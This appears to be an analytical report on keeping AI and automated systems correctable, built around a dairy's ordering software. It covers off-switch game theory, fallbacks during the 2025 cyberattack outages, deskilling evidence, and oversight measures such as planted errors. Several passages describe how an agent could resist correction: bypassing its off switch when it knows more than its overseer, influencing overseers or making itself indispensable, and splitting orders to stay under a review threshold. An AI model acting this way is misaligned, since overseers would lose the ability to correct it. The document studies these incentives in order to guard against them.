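| Buy without asking | 0.6 × €1,000 − 0.4 × €1,000 = €200 |
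| Switch itself off | €0 |
| Ask the planner | 0.6 × €1,000 = €600 |

The system does best by asking, because the human planner will allow the purchase only if it is a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, a system never does worse by waiting for their decision, and does strictly better whenever it assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. It therefore has an incentive to leave its off switch working.

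Planners make mistakes, however. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the purchase is good, with $p$ above one half, and let $e$ be the share of decisions the planner gets wrong. In thousands of euros, buying without asking is worth $2p - 1$ and asking is worth $p - e$, so asking is better only if

$$e < 1 - p$$

The agent should ask the planner only if the planner is wrong less often than the agent expects to be. An agent that is 60% sure of its decision should ask a planner who is wrong less than 40% of the time, while one that is 95% sure should ask only a planner who is wrong less than 5% of the time. An agent with no doubts gains nothing from asking even a perfect planner.

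Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and reached a similar conclusion. They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people can make mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

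Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. At the dairy, an agent with serious doubts about all 8,000 daily order lines would ask about each one, and the planner would be back to 22 hours of approvals. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, so an agent's stated confidence needs to match how often it is right.

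The game also shows that the stock rule fails to learn from corrections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person switching off a machine with a bolt of lightning doing the same. Only the person's action is evidence of whether the machine was doing the right thing. The stock rule treats a planner's cut like the lightning and makes up the missing 300 pots. A better program could treat the cut as evidence that its target is too high and lower the target a little, but not by the full 300, because planners' changes are often wrong too.

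### Where the off-switch result breaks down

The game assumes that asking costs nothing. If the agent is 95% sure about the strawberries, asking a perfect planner raises the expected result by only €50, from €900 to €950. If the price rises by €60 while the agent waits for an answer, it does better by buying at once. Delay nearly always costs something in production, so the assumption will often be wrong.

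Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their analysis. In their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only by waiting for the person to decide. If it could learn this another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

The most serious objection is that a machine can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person if it has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely.

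| Result of running the code | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is old or new. The user's best policy is then to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which gives an average payoff of (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, it bypasses the user half the time, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 for both of them.

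Garber and colleagues found that giving people more information can even make the machine ask less often, as can letting the two sides exchange a limited amount of information. The problem disappears if the machine can tell the person everything it has observed, because it can then always leave the decision to them. That seems achievable for one strawberry order, but much less so for a forecast built from years of sales in 200 shops.

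Garber and colleagues assume that the machine's only goal is the shared result. A designer can also reward it for leaving the switch alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds this kind of reward to their game and gives a set of goals that guarantees the machine will accept correction in a single decision. It then extends the approach to several decisions. The guarantee depends on the machine having those goals, which training may not achieve.

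Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that treats its goal as settled gains from making an override less likely, because the chance that people will override it lowers how much of almost any goal it can expect to achieve. The agent could do this without harming anyone, by influencing the people in charge or making itself indispensable, so that they keep the power to override it but never use it. Clark accepts that having this incentive doesn't determine what any particular system will do, since avoiding correction may hinder its goal more than it helps.

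*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that some leading language models have resisted interruption in experiments, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the evidence doesn't yet show that such resistance is widespread.

An agent that places orders could avoid correction in less dramatic ways than disabling its off switch. Suppose it earns points for keeping shops in stock, and a planner reviews every order above €120 and cuts some of them. If the agent splits a €300 order into three of €100, none of them reaches the planner. It could learn to do this by trial and error, because small orders arrive in full more often than large ones. A daily limit on each shop's total orders would stop the agent from getting round the threshold this way.

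## Whether the work can continue with the system switched off

A daily limit can contain an unreliable ordering agent, but sometimes the dairy will have to switch the agent off altogether. If nobody can supply its 200 shops with yoghurt the next morning without the software, managers may reasonably decide to leave a faulty system running. Clark argued that an agent with a settled goal could gain from making itself indispensable, but an ordinary ordering program can become indispensable without that incentive, because people stop doing the work themselves.

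A fallback consists of the people, records and procedures that keep work going when the system is off. The best evidence on fallbacks comes from cyberattacks on several large companies in 2025. The companies lost ordinary software for jobs such as taking orders and paying suppliers. AI did not cause these outages, but they forced the companies to find out quickly how much they could do without the software.

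### What a fallback needs

A working fallback has at least five parts, and the lack of any one of them can stop the rest from working:

- The dairy needs current records outside the system, including stock, open orders and recipes. Last week's printout would be wrong for nearly every shop.
- It needs enough people who know the work. If writing an order line by hand takes two minutes, 8,000 lines take 267 hours, or a full shift for 33 people.
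- Those people need authority to act. Someone on the night shift must be allowed to stop the software, ration strawberry yoghurt and spend money without the usual approval screen.
- Suppliers and customers must be able to deal by other means. A fruit supplier that accepts orders only through a website can't do much with a fax.
- The dairy needs a safe way to restart. If planners send a shop 400 pots on a paper order and nobody enters the delivery, the software may order the same 400 again.

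### The outages of 2025

A planned switch-off of a single AI planner should be easier to handle than a cyberattack, which comes without warning, can cut off email and records along with the planning software, and forces the company to look for intruders before it restarts anything. But all four companies below switched off at least some of their systems themselves to contain the attack, so part of the damage came from switching systems off without an adequate fallback.

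The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had the least to fall back on. Its first response to the attack, which it announced on 2 September, was to shut down all its systems worldwide (JLR, 2025). Car production stopped for about five weeks, restarted in phases from 8 October and was back to normal by mid-November. According to JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), the company first restored invoicing, so that it could pay its suppliers, and the warehouse that supplies spare parts. It also set up a £500 million scheme that gave suppliers cash as soon as JLR scheduled production. A backup way to order parts wouldn't have helped for long if the suppliers had run out of money.

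JLR put the direct cost of the attack at £196 million for the quarter to September. Revenue in that quarter was 24% lower than a year earlier. The fall was 39% in the next quarter (JLR, 2026), because new cars took time to reach dealers around the world after production resumed. US tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models also affected JLR's results that year, so the attack doesn't account for all of the decline.

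On 29 September, the Japanese drinks company Asahi found encrypted files on its computers and, four hours later, disconnected its network and isolated its data centre. Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026) explains that the attackers encrypted only some of the servers, but that isolating the data centre cut staff off from all the business systems in it. Asahi also suspended its backup system to protect its backup copies. According to a news report on LexisNexis, the attack did not directly affect the factories, but they had to stop because of the company-wide failure.

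The factories resumed about a week later, while staff took orders in person, by phone and by fax (Insurance Journal, *Cyberattack Cripples Asahi Operations, Lifts Rival Brewers*, 2025). A spokesperson said in November that shipments were at 10% of normal. But according to *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025), the beer business's October revenue was over 90% of the previous year's. The business was shipping about 10% of its product lines, including best-sellers such as Super Dry, which probably explains the difference.

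The fallback probably worked less well than October's results suggested. In November, beer revenue fell to the upper 70s as a percentage of the year before. Just Food reported that Asahi blamed this partly on a rush of orders when shipments resumed and partly on limits on gift packs. Over the three months to December, revenue on the same measure was in the low 80s for beer, about 70% for soft drinks and about 90% for food. Electronic ordering returned in early December, and delivery times were normal by February 2026. Adnkronos' *Asahi Group's Net Profit Falls 36.7 Pct in 2025* (2026) reports that all products were shipping again by April and puts the total impact at nearly 40 billion yen.

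The British retailer Marks & Spencer kept its shops open after a cyber attack in April 2025, but it suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks. Customers could not collect online orders from shops for almost four months, according to the BBC's *M&S profits almost wiped out after cyber hack hit sales*. Sales of fashion and home goods fell by 16.4% over the half-year.

M&S's food sales rose by 7.8%, but S&P Global's *Retailers cyber attack recovery is slowed by logistical scale and complexity* (2025) points out that working by hand without the usual systems brought extra waste and transport costs. Retail Gazette's *Results* reports that the profit margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The company estimated the total cost of the attack at about £300 million, according to Insurance Journal's *M&S First-Half Profit Hammered by Impact of Cyber Hack* (2025), and received £100 million from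 insurance.

United Natural Foods (UNFI), an American food wholesaler, recovered fastest of the four. After a cyberattack in June, it shut down critical systems and supplied shops through manual workarounds. The workarounds raised its operating costs, and Nosh's *UNFI Sustains Up To $75M Loss From Cybersecurity Incident* also reports more spoiled food and higher purchasing costs. UNFI restored its main ordering system within ten days and most other functions by late June. It expected to lose up to $400 million in sales and $50 million in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, according to Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales*.

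Cybersecurity Dive reports that UNFI had quarterly sales of $7.7 billion and lost about 5% of sales growth to the attack. The drop was larger in the worst weeks. If UNFI lost the whole $400 million within three weeks, its sales in that time were a little under four-fifths of normal.

### What could go back to paper

A similar attack in December 2026 stopped all 15 plants of the South Korean battery maker LG Energy Solution. The company shut down its networks on a Sunday as a precaution. Seven plants had passed security checks and restarted by Monday, according to Antoniuk's *Battery giant LG Energy Solution restarts some factories after cyberattack halts production* (2026), and 13 were running by Tuesday, according to The Korea Times' *LG Energy resumes operations at 13 plants after cyberattack* (2026). The company had found no sign that the attackers had taken control of factory equipment,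 which probably helped it restart quickly.

| Company | What stopped | Work done by hand | Business kept | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLR | Car production | No car production | No output for about five weeks | Normal output after about ten weeks |
| Asahi | Most factories for about a week; electronic orders | Orders and shipping | 70–90% of revenue over three months | Electronic orders after nine weeks; all products by April |
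| M&S | Online clothing orders | Parts of food supply | 84% of fashion and home sales over six months; food sales grew | Online clothing after seven weeks; collection after almost four months |
| UNFI | Electronic orders and much distribution | Workarounds to supply shops | About 95% of sales over the quarter | Ordering within ten days; most functions within the month |
| LG Energy Solution | All 15 battery plants | No battery production | No output at first | 13 plants within two days |

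People could switch to paper when the work was telling someone which existing goods to send where. A clerk can write "50 cases of Super Dry" on a form, and a driver can deliver them. Paper could not replace an online shop, because the only other way customers can reach it is by going to a store. Paper is also poorly suited to car production, since many different parts must reach the line in the right order, and one missing part can hold up a car.

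Paper also works better when a company handles fewer products. If the dairy cut its forty kinds of yoghurt to the four best-sellers, it would have 800 order lines a day instead of 8,000, and four people could write them in a shift. Asahi made a similar choice, but it also gave priority to infant formula and baby food, which customers can't easily do without. A company that ranks its products in advance can make such choices calmly, instead of serving customers in the order they telephone.

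### AI systems withdrawn in 2026

The most comparable case of a company withdrawing an actual AI system is Starbucks's stock-counting app. Starbucks announced the app in September 2025 to count milk and syrups in its coffee shops, so that the company could send more of whatever was running low. It retired the app in May 2026. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites reports that the app miscounted stock and overlooked bottles on the shelf. A shift supervisor said that shops received too little of a product when the app overcounted it.

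When Starbucks stopped using its AI-based inventory counting app, staff went back to counting by hand. They already knew how, because the app had covered only part of the stock and they still counted the rest by hand every day. Chain Store Age's *Starbucks reportedly stops using AI-based inventory counting app* reproduces an internal statement that told staff to count milk and syrups the way they counted everything else in the shop.

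In March 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the US Department of Defense ordered staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models within six months. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff went back to searching data in Excel, while others delayed because they were still building automated work on Claude. Certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, well beyond the deadline. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that within days of the order, an official memo allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative".

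The Pentagon used Claude mostly for office and intelligence work, not production, but a factory could face the same problem when replacing an AI system. A source told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing a different model was simple, but rebuilding everything that staff had connected to the old one was slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, also worried that people would keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes while the new model made different ones. Planners who return to an older program after years with an AI system would also have to relearn the older program's weaknesses.

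### When switching off is worth the cost

A manager who suspects a fault has to compare the harm from carrying on with the cost of stopping. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is faulty and $D$ the damage a fault would do before people finish checking. Normal output earns $m$ a day, the system stays off for $T$ days, the fallback keeps a share $k$ of normal earnings, and restarting costs $R$. Switching off makes financial sense only if

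$$pD > (1-k)\,mT + R$$

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30% chance that the dairy's forecasts have gone wrong (all figures here are invented). If they have, the dairy will waste €200,000 of yoghurt in the five days it takes to find out, so the expected harm is €60,000. Normal output earns €30,000 a day, and a restart costs €20,000.

| Share of earnings the fallback keeps | Cost of switching off for five days | How likely a fault must be to justify it |
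|---|---|---|
| None | €170,000 | 85% |
| 50% | €95,000 | 48% |
| 80% | €50,000 | 25% |
| 95% | €27,500 | 14% |

A good fallback lets people switch a system off earlier, on weaker evidence. If the dairy has a fallback that keeps 80% of its earnings, it can switch the software off now, at a 30% chance of a fault. Without one, it should keep the software running until it is 85% sure there is a fault, and by then much of the yoghurt would have been thrown away.

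The calculation leaves out cheaper corrections. A temporary cap on orders might prevent most of the waste without switching the system off, and the planner should probably try that first. The calculation also assumes that each day off costs the same, but customers may not come back after a long outage. Kirin, one of Asahi's rivals, sold 19% more beer in October 2025 than a year earlier. Finally, the calculation covers only the dairy's own money. If the suspected fault could put nuts in plain yoghurt, the dairy should stop the line whatever the table shows.

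### What a fallback is worth

Keeping a fallback ready costs money every year, even if no one uses it. Suppose the dairy pays €40,000 a year for spare planning staff, practice days and separate records, and this lets it keep 80% of its earnings during an outage.

A fallback saves little by improving decisions about suspected faults. In the example, the dairy expects to lose €60,000 without a fallback, because it keeps the software on, and loses €50,000 with one, because it switches the software off. If such a suspicion arises once a year, the fallback's expected saving is €10,000 a year.

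The fallback saves much more in an outage the dairy did not choose. Over five days it preserves €120,000 of earnings, so if such an outage has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, the fallback is worth €12,000 a year. That brings the yearly benefit to €22,000, still well short of the cost. But if an outage lasted nine weeks, as long as Asahi went without electronic ordering, the fallback would be worth about €1.5 million. Even if this happened only once in 20 years, it would add about €76,000 to the yearly benefit.

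The case for the fallback therefore depends largely on a rare, long outage whose probability nobody knows well. In most years the €40,000 will seem wasted, which helps explain why companies let fallbacks lapse. A cheaper fallback that keeps 50% of earnings may be a better buy than an expensive one that keeps 95%, because the first few products and customers bring in the most money.

### Older software as a fallback

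When the dairy switches off an AI system, it could return to a program that uses the simple stock rule rather than to paper. The program handles all 8,000 lines in moments, and a planner can follow the rule.

Earlier results suggest what the dairy would lose. In Baek and colleagues' simulated ordering problems, the formula alone scored 83% as much as the best arrangement with a language model. With unpredictable deliveries it scored only 40% as much, because it kept counting lost orders. An older program may therefore be a good fallback in a normal week but a poor one during a transport strike, unless a planner corrects its records. In the two buildings where Luo and colleagues tested a learned controller, going back to the old one would have kept the cooling running but used about 10% more energy in one building and 15% more in the other. The daily switching in their trials also regularly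 confirmed that the old controller still worked.

Older AI models can also keep work going when newer ones are switched off. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available. The software company Cosmic moved some of its customers' agents to one of these, Opus 4.8, and restored the newer models on 1 July, when Anthropic made them available again, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). The rerouted agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until someone switched them back, which was a sensible precaution because it let people choose when to make the change.

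An older model from the same supplier doesn't help when the supplier becomes unavailable, as one did for the Department of Defense. An old planning program can also fail along with the system it backs up. One running in Asahi's data centre would have gone down with everything else. The dairy would need to run its old program on a separate computer, with its own copy of the day's stock and orders.

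The old program also needs upkeep. If the dairy has added six flavours and changed its fruit supplier since it last used the program, the program will lack those flavours and have the wrong lead time for fruit. Asahi now plans regular reviews and drills of its recovery procedures. The dairy could run a similar drill by using the old program to place one ordinary day's orders each month, then restarting the AI system from the records the planners kept. If a flavour was missing, the dairy would lose a few sales that day, and somebody could add the flavour before the dairy had to depend on the program.

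## How oversight weakens as reliance grows

A manager can easily cancel a monthly drill when the ordering software hasn't failed for a year, and the software usually won't fail that month either. Reliance tends to grow through sensible decisions like this one, so a company can lose the ability to correct a system without anybody deciding to give it up.

### From fewer errors to a costly stop

Suppose that when the software is new, the dairy's planners change 400 of its orders a day. At five minutes each, that is 33 hours of work, enough for four people. Two years later, the forecasts are much better and only 40 orders a day need changing, which takes one planner a morning. The dairy doesn't replace the other three planners as they leave.

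The remaining planner gets a tenth of the old team's practice and has little reason to read each line closely. Somebody adds a button that approves a whole page at once. The warehouse starts setting its shifts from the software's orders, the haulage firm books lorries from them, and the fruit supplier plans its own purchases from the forecast. Each connection saves money but adds something to rearrange if the software stops. By then the dairy has one planner but would need four just to write paper orders for its best-sellers. Stopping the software now costs more, so a manager who suspects a fault needs stronger evidence to justify a stop, and the planner is less able to provide it.

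The steps can come in another order. A plant may buy an AI system because its experienced operators have already retired.

As reliance grows, attention, skill, staff numbers and bargaining power all decline. They need different remedies and recover at different speeds. One bad week may restore a planner's attention, but hiring and training three more planners takes months. Bargaining power is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the dairy pays €100,000 a year for its software and a competing product costs €90,000, but switching would cost €150,000. Spread over a three-year contract, switching adds €50,000 a year, so the supplier can raise its price to nearly €140,000 before leaving would save the dairy money. The supplier can also refuse to add a better log or a separate off switch.

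| Loss | At the dairy | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The planner approves orders without reading them | Seconds spent on each line; errors found when someone rechecks a random sample of approved lines |
| Skill | The planner reads an order but can't tell that it is wrong, or can't write a better one | Accuracy of orders written without the software's help; time taken to steady a tank by hand |
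| Staff | Too few people can do the work | Number of people on each shift who have done the job by hand in the past three months |
| Bargaining power | The dairy can't afford to leave its supplier | Cost and time of a switch; price rises at renewal; requested changes that the supplier refused |

Most companies already count overrides, but the count alone is a poor guide to oversight. A fall from 400 a day to 40 could mean that the software improved or that the planner stopped checking. Rechecking a sample of approved lines can show which happened.

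### Bainbridge on lost skill

Bainbridge's argument about skill is at least as important as her worry about monitoring. She writes that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with the fewest possible actions and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. The skill of judging how far to turn a valve, and when, fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become a novice again.

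Such an operator usually takes over when something has already gone wrong. If the temperature starts swinging, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was clumsy. Correcting clumsy adjustments adds to their work. Bainbridge concluded that the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Operators can lose knowledge as well as manual skill. She argued that people can recall what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators couldn't be expected to have. The same could happen at Yokkaichi, where anyone hired since the AI took over the two valves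 may never have adjusted them by hand.

Never having learned a skill is more worrying than being out of practice, because a refresher course can't restore what a person never knew. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates the point for monitoring: unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what to look for, and would be useless if they had to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. A company is unlikely to accept this when it sets the training budget for a plant that hasn't had a problem for three years.

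### Skill loss in simulated plants

For years, plant managers suspected that advanced process control, software that continually adjusts a unit's setpoints, was making operators worse at their jobs. In *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (Chemical Processing, 2023), Dave Strobhar of the Center for Operator Performance, an industry research group, describes a test the group commissioned from James Henry at Lamar University. Engineering students spent about three weeks learning to run a simulated distillation column by hand, then worked with the advanced controls on for different lengths of time before returning to manual control.

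After one week with the controls on, the students had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks their accuracy had fallen from about 60% to 30%, and it stayed there however much longer they went without practice. Strobhar expects real operators to score higher but show the same pattern, as they have in other comparisons with students. The same pattern is plausible, but it is less certain that operators would decline as quickly, because students who were only 60% accurate after training started with less skill than someone with ten years in a control room.

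*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments with 80 engineering students each. In week 1, students had two hours to learn to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which meant setting valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes. Some had a half-hour refresher in week 2. In week 3, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table gives the average output, in litres, for students with no refresher and for those who practised the start-up four more times with the manual.

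| Start-up procedure | No refresher, week 1 | No refresher, week 3 | Practice, week 1 | Practice, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of 13 steps | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Steps that depend on a temperature | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

The falls look larger than they were, because the week 1 figure is each student's best of four attempts and the week 3 figure is the first attempt. It is fairer to compare the groups in week 3, when the students who had practised did much better. In the second experiment, however, the three kinds of refresher taken together didn't raise output significantly. Frank and Kluge expect job experience to slow the loss without preventing it. They also caution that results after two weeks without practice can't be extended to months or years.

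Operators in real plants may get more practice than these experiments allow, because advanced controls are often off. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports that these controls ran 86% of the time on average in one survey and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. At 77%, people work without the controls for the equivalent of 12 weeks a year. Plants sometimes abandon a controller that is too hard to maintain, so reliance can shrink as well as grow. But a more dependable AI system would be off less often, so operators would get less of this practice.

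### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurement of skill loss after using AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date.

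The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The estimated fall is six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

This finding is more troubling than one from a student experiment because the doctors were experienced and the outcome matters to patients. But the study compares two periods, and something else may have changed between them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the mix of patients differed and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation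 and identifies no other study with direct evidence of clinical skill loss.

A later trial suggests otherwise. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and then fell to 36.3%, but when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than the first.

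The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the Polish one, though they leave room for a smaller one. The two studies used different software and measured different things. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the AI, because it didn't help them find more polyps. The evidence so far doesn't justify telling a factory that its experts will lose a fifth of their skill in three months, or that they won't lose any.

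### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software development offers better data on attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

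Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, even though their oversight appeared to decline. In Anthropic's figures, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users interrupted 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but experienced users also set harder tasks, which probably need more interruptions, and the figures don't measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

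A test with planted errors can show how often people catch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

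In normal use, people approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so people evidently still disagree with the agent when it asks about something large enough to think about. A planner might likewise do better with one question about next week's strawberry promotion than with 200 separate order lines to approve.

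An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had stopped asking for approval by default. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose. Even so, these numbers should alarm a company that relies on a tired person to approve commands.

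### When fewer errors make up for weaker checks

People can be safer when they are less attentive if the system also makes fewer errors. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong, and people catch 80% of the errors. The system then improves until only 100 are wrong, while the share that people catch drops to 20%. With $E$ errors and a share $c$ caught, the number missed is $E(1-c)$, which falls from 200 to 80.

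| | Early system, attentive people | Better system, inattentive people | Better system in a bad period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Caught | 800 | 20 | 200 |
| Missed | 200 | 80 | 800 |

Missed errors fall from 200 to 80, even though oversight has become much worse. The change does more harm overall only if each missed error is now more than

$$\frac{200}{80} = 2.5$$

times as harmful as before. Even if people stopped checking altogether, the better system would let through only 100 errors, half the original number.

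There is a strong case for accepting weaker oversight. Strobhar points out that advanced control runs a plant as an experienced operator would, whoever is on shift, which helps when the plant's experts are retiring. Keeping operators in practice costs money, and some of their skills may stop being useful, much as few accountants now need to add long columns in their heads. The automatic check in Anthropic's test was also far better than the people it replaced.

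Still, a ratio of 2.5 isn't hard to reach. If planners used to spot a faulty forecast after two days and now take six, a daily surplus does three times the damage. One error can also spread further when the same software serves all 200 shops.

The last column of the table shows a different danger. A new supplier or a change in what customers buy could push errors back up to 1,000 for a time, and people who have lost the habit of checking would miss 800 of them. If such periods take up a fraction $f$ of the year, the average number missed is

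$$80(1-f) + 800f$$

This passes the original 200 when $f$ is one sixth, or about two months a year. With shorter bad periods, there would still be fewer errors than before. So whether the dairy should worry depends less on how inattentive its planner has become than on how long mistakes last, how far they spread and how often the system meets conditions it handles badly. The dairy can estimate all of these from its own records.

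### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that the same process could happen to a whole economy. In its account, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through a series of small advances in AI, even if no system rebels and there is no single breakthrough.

The argument is that these institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people have influence through what they can withhold. If AI does more of the work at lower cost, organisations need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Companies that keep relying on people are then at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a much smaller dairy, with sales of €20 million a year, spends €200,000 of that on planners who could run it without the software.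 A rival without such planners can undercut its prices by 1%, which is a lot in a business whose profit may be only 2% or 3% of sales. Each company can regret where this leads and still be unable to stop alone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the eventual loss of influence could amount to an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity wouldn't recover.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if AI keeps improving, companies may adopt it more slowly than the argument requires. The managers HFS studied had software that could act by itself, but they still insisted on approving its decisions.

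Competition can also hurt fragile companies. Kirin gained customers when Asahi's systems went down. But long outages are rare, and a cautious company may lose its customers to a cheaper rival years before its caution proves useful.

People could also change the rules, for example by requiring every dairy by law to keep a working fallback, so that none could undercut the others by dropping it. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still strengthen human influence, and call for regulation and international coordination. But they worry that people's political influence could weaken too, for instance if a government came to depend more on taxing AI companies than on taxing wages. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, and they call for more research and data. It is easy to believe that an individual firm faces cost pressure, but the claim that this pressure adds up to a permanent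 loss of human control depends on many further steps, and the evidence from factories and warehouses covers only the first few.

### Keeping people able to step in

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Industry has several possible solutions, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Practice has the best support. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Some plants turn advanced control off for a week at a time, which Strobhar calls very expensive training. It may also be badly timed. If operators lost skill as fast as the Lamar students, a manual week each quarter would leave them at their lowest level for about ten weeks out of 13. Strobhar thinks an hour a shift might work better, though he has no data on it. That would also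 be expensive, because with three shifts a day the plant would run without the controller for 1,095 hours a year, or six and a half weeks.

Planners can practise with less disruption, because the software can keep sending its orders while they do. A planner could write orders for 20 product lines before seeing the software's figures, then compare both with what customers bought. At two minutes a line, this takes 40 minutes and provides the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential. It would also show whether the planner still knows anything that the software's figures don't reflect.

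Simulators let operators practise dangerous situations, and Frank and Kluge's results suggest that even half an hour helps. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Chemical Processing's *Operator Training* warns that trainers may use such tools badly, or not at all, unless someone sets measurable goals and writes lesson plans. Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance* describes a cheaper option, occasional one-hour decision-making exercises at the start of a shift. The Center for Operator Performance found these easy to adapt from military training, but that doesn't show that operators handle faults better afterwards.

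No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies. She found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker go further, arguing that departing from a procedure can be safer in a situation its writers didn't foresee. They cite two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots didn't know about the software that was forcing the nose down. Grading operators in drills only on whether they follow the procedure could discourage the improvisation that a new fault requires.

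Planted errors are a good way to measure attention. The dairy could put wrong lines into the approval queue and block them from going out, much as Anthropic's researchers did. It would need a fair number of them for a precise estimate. If a planner catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 82%, while catching 60 out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether planted errors also make people more attentive. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling planners that some wrong lines are tests might avoid this. For a nuclear reactor, the errors should be planted in a simulator rather than in the live system.

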